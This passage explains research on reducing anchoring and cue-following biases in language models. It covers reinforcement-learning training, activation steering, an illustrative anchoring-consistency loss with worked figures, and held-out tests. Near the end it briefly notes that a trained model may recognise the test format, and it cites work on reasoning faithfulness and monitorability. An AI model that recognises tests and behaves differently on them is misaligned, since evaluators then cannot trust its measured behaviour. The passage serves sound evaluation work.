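Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to ignore misleading cues. Their training prompts claimed that most people had chosen one of two answers. The claimed majority was right exactly half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. They also penalised the model when it followed the majority to a wrong answer. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on prompts whose cues pointed to the wrong answer from 70% to 83%, and made it more resistant to cues that were absent from training.

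Part of this gain came from the model answering questions better in general. On a validation set of 246 questions, its accuracy without a cue rose from 66% to 81%. The gap between its accuracy with correct cues and with wrong cues is a better measure of a cue's influence. For the majority claim, this gap was 8 points before training and 10 after, a difference that could be due to chance. For irrelevant information, which the model had not trained on, the gap fell from 33 points to 8.

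### Adjusting activations while the model runs

Huang and colleagues, in *CogBias*, tried to reduce bias without changing the model's weights. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in their advice, with one version encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They recorded the model's activations for each version and calculated the average difference, v. When the model answered a new question, they subtracted a multiple of that difference at one layer:

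new activations = old activations − α × v.

Suppose one activation averages 2.0 with the encouraging advice and 0.5 with the discouraging advice, so its entry in v is 1.5. Setting α to 1 would lower a value of 2.0 to 0.5, but setting it to 3 would lower it to −2.5, far below the average with the discouraging advice. For the group of biases that includes anchoring, the best values of α were 2.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.0, the highest tested, for Qwen2.5-72B.

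These settings reduced this group of biases by an average of 28% across the two models. On 25 tests of other abilities, Llama's average score fell by less than one point, but Qwen's fell by 19.

The correction may not be specific to bias. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. This may be because a large disturbance makes the model less responsive to everything in the prompt. Under the benchmark's main anchoring measure, an answer counts as biased if it moves by more than ten points when the researchers add the trigger, so a model that always answered 50% would appear unbiased.

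The advice itself is another concern. For the group that includes anchoring, the two versions of the advice were that similar past cases are often a reliable guide and that they are not. The difference between them may represent the model's general willingness to rely on past cases. If so, subtracting it could make the payments company's model ignore the company's record of 3 outages in 60 months.

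A narrower correction might avoid this. Owusu and colleagues found that high and low anchors affect a model through largely the same connections, so one correction might cover both. It would still have to let the model use reliable figures. The payments company could apply such corrections only to a model whose internal activations it can access, which excludes most commercial models.

### An illustrative training objective

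A developer could combine forecast training with consistency training. The following objective is an illustration, not a published method:

loss = (p − y)² + λ × [L(p after high anchor) − L(p after low anchor)]².

Here p is the forecast, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and L is the log odds. The first term uses the forecast made without an anchor, and the second uses forecasts made after irrelevant high and low anchors. The weight λ determines how much the anchoring penalty counts, and the model is trained to minimize the average loss.

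Suppose the model forecasts an 8% chance of an outage with no anchor, 12% after a high anchor and 5% after a low one, and there is no outage. The forecast error is 0.0064. The two anchored answers differ by 0.95 in log odds, or 0.91 squared, so a λ of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.0091 and the loss is 0.0155. If the model answered 8% every time, the loss would be 0.0064. The loss still needs the forecast error term, because a model that always answered 50% would have no anchoring penalty.

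Applying the same penalty to informative anchors would teach the model to ignore evidence. Suppose reliable records show that half the companies in a group have outages in 2% of months and the other half in 20%. A model that reports these rates has an average forecast error of 0.090, and one that ignores the records and always answers 11% has an error of 0.098. But the log-odds gap between 2% and 20% is 2.5, so the penalty adds 0.063 to the loss of the model that uses the records. Its total loss is then 0.153, compared with 0.098 for the model that ignores them, so training would favour the less accurate model.

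The developer should therefore apply the penalty only to irrelevant numbers. The training data should also include examples with real figures from reliable sources, scored only on forecast error, so that using good evidence improves the model's score.

Correcting a bias can also produce the opposite bias. Kraishan found that anchors moved models' answers in the same direction as people's, but the other five biases in the study mostly ran in the opposite direction. Earlier training against human biases is one possible cause, though the study doesn't establish it.

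### Tests for a trained model

If every irrelevant anchor in training comes from a "random-number generator", the model may learn to ignore sentences containing that phrase but still anchor on the newsletter's 80%. It may also recognise the format of the test, much as models recognise famous psychology experiments. Developers can detect these and other failures by testing the model on prompts kept out of training, preferably written by someone else.

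| Possible failure | Held-out test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists only the trained cue | New kinds of irrelevant number, in new positions and units | The anchoring index falls only for the trained kind |
| It ignores evidence | Real figures from reliable sources | The index for reliable figures falls too, and the Brier score gets worse |
| It recognises the test | Unlabelled irrelevant numbers in ordinary emails and reports | These numbers still move the forecasts |
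| It gives nearly the same forecast every time | Questions that resolve after training | The Brier score is no better than the base rate's |
| It misjudges rare disasters | Events with known probabilities in a simulator not used for training | Large errors in log odds |
| It loses other abilities | Unrelated tasks | Lower scores than before training |

Later training can bring a bias back, so the payments company should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. After 125 steps of further training on harmless instructions, Gupta and colleagues' models began to follow cues more often again, although the same training also made the original models follow cues more often. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), one method of shortening a model's reasoning increased the effect of a cue on Olmo3-7B by 15 percentage points.
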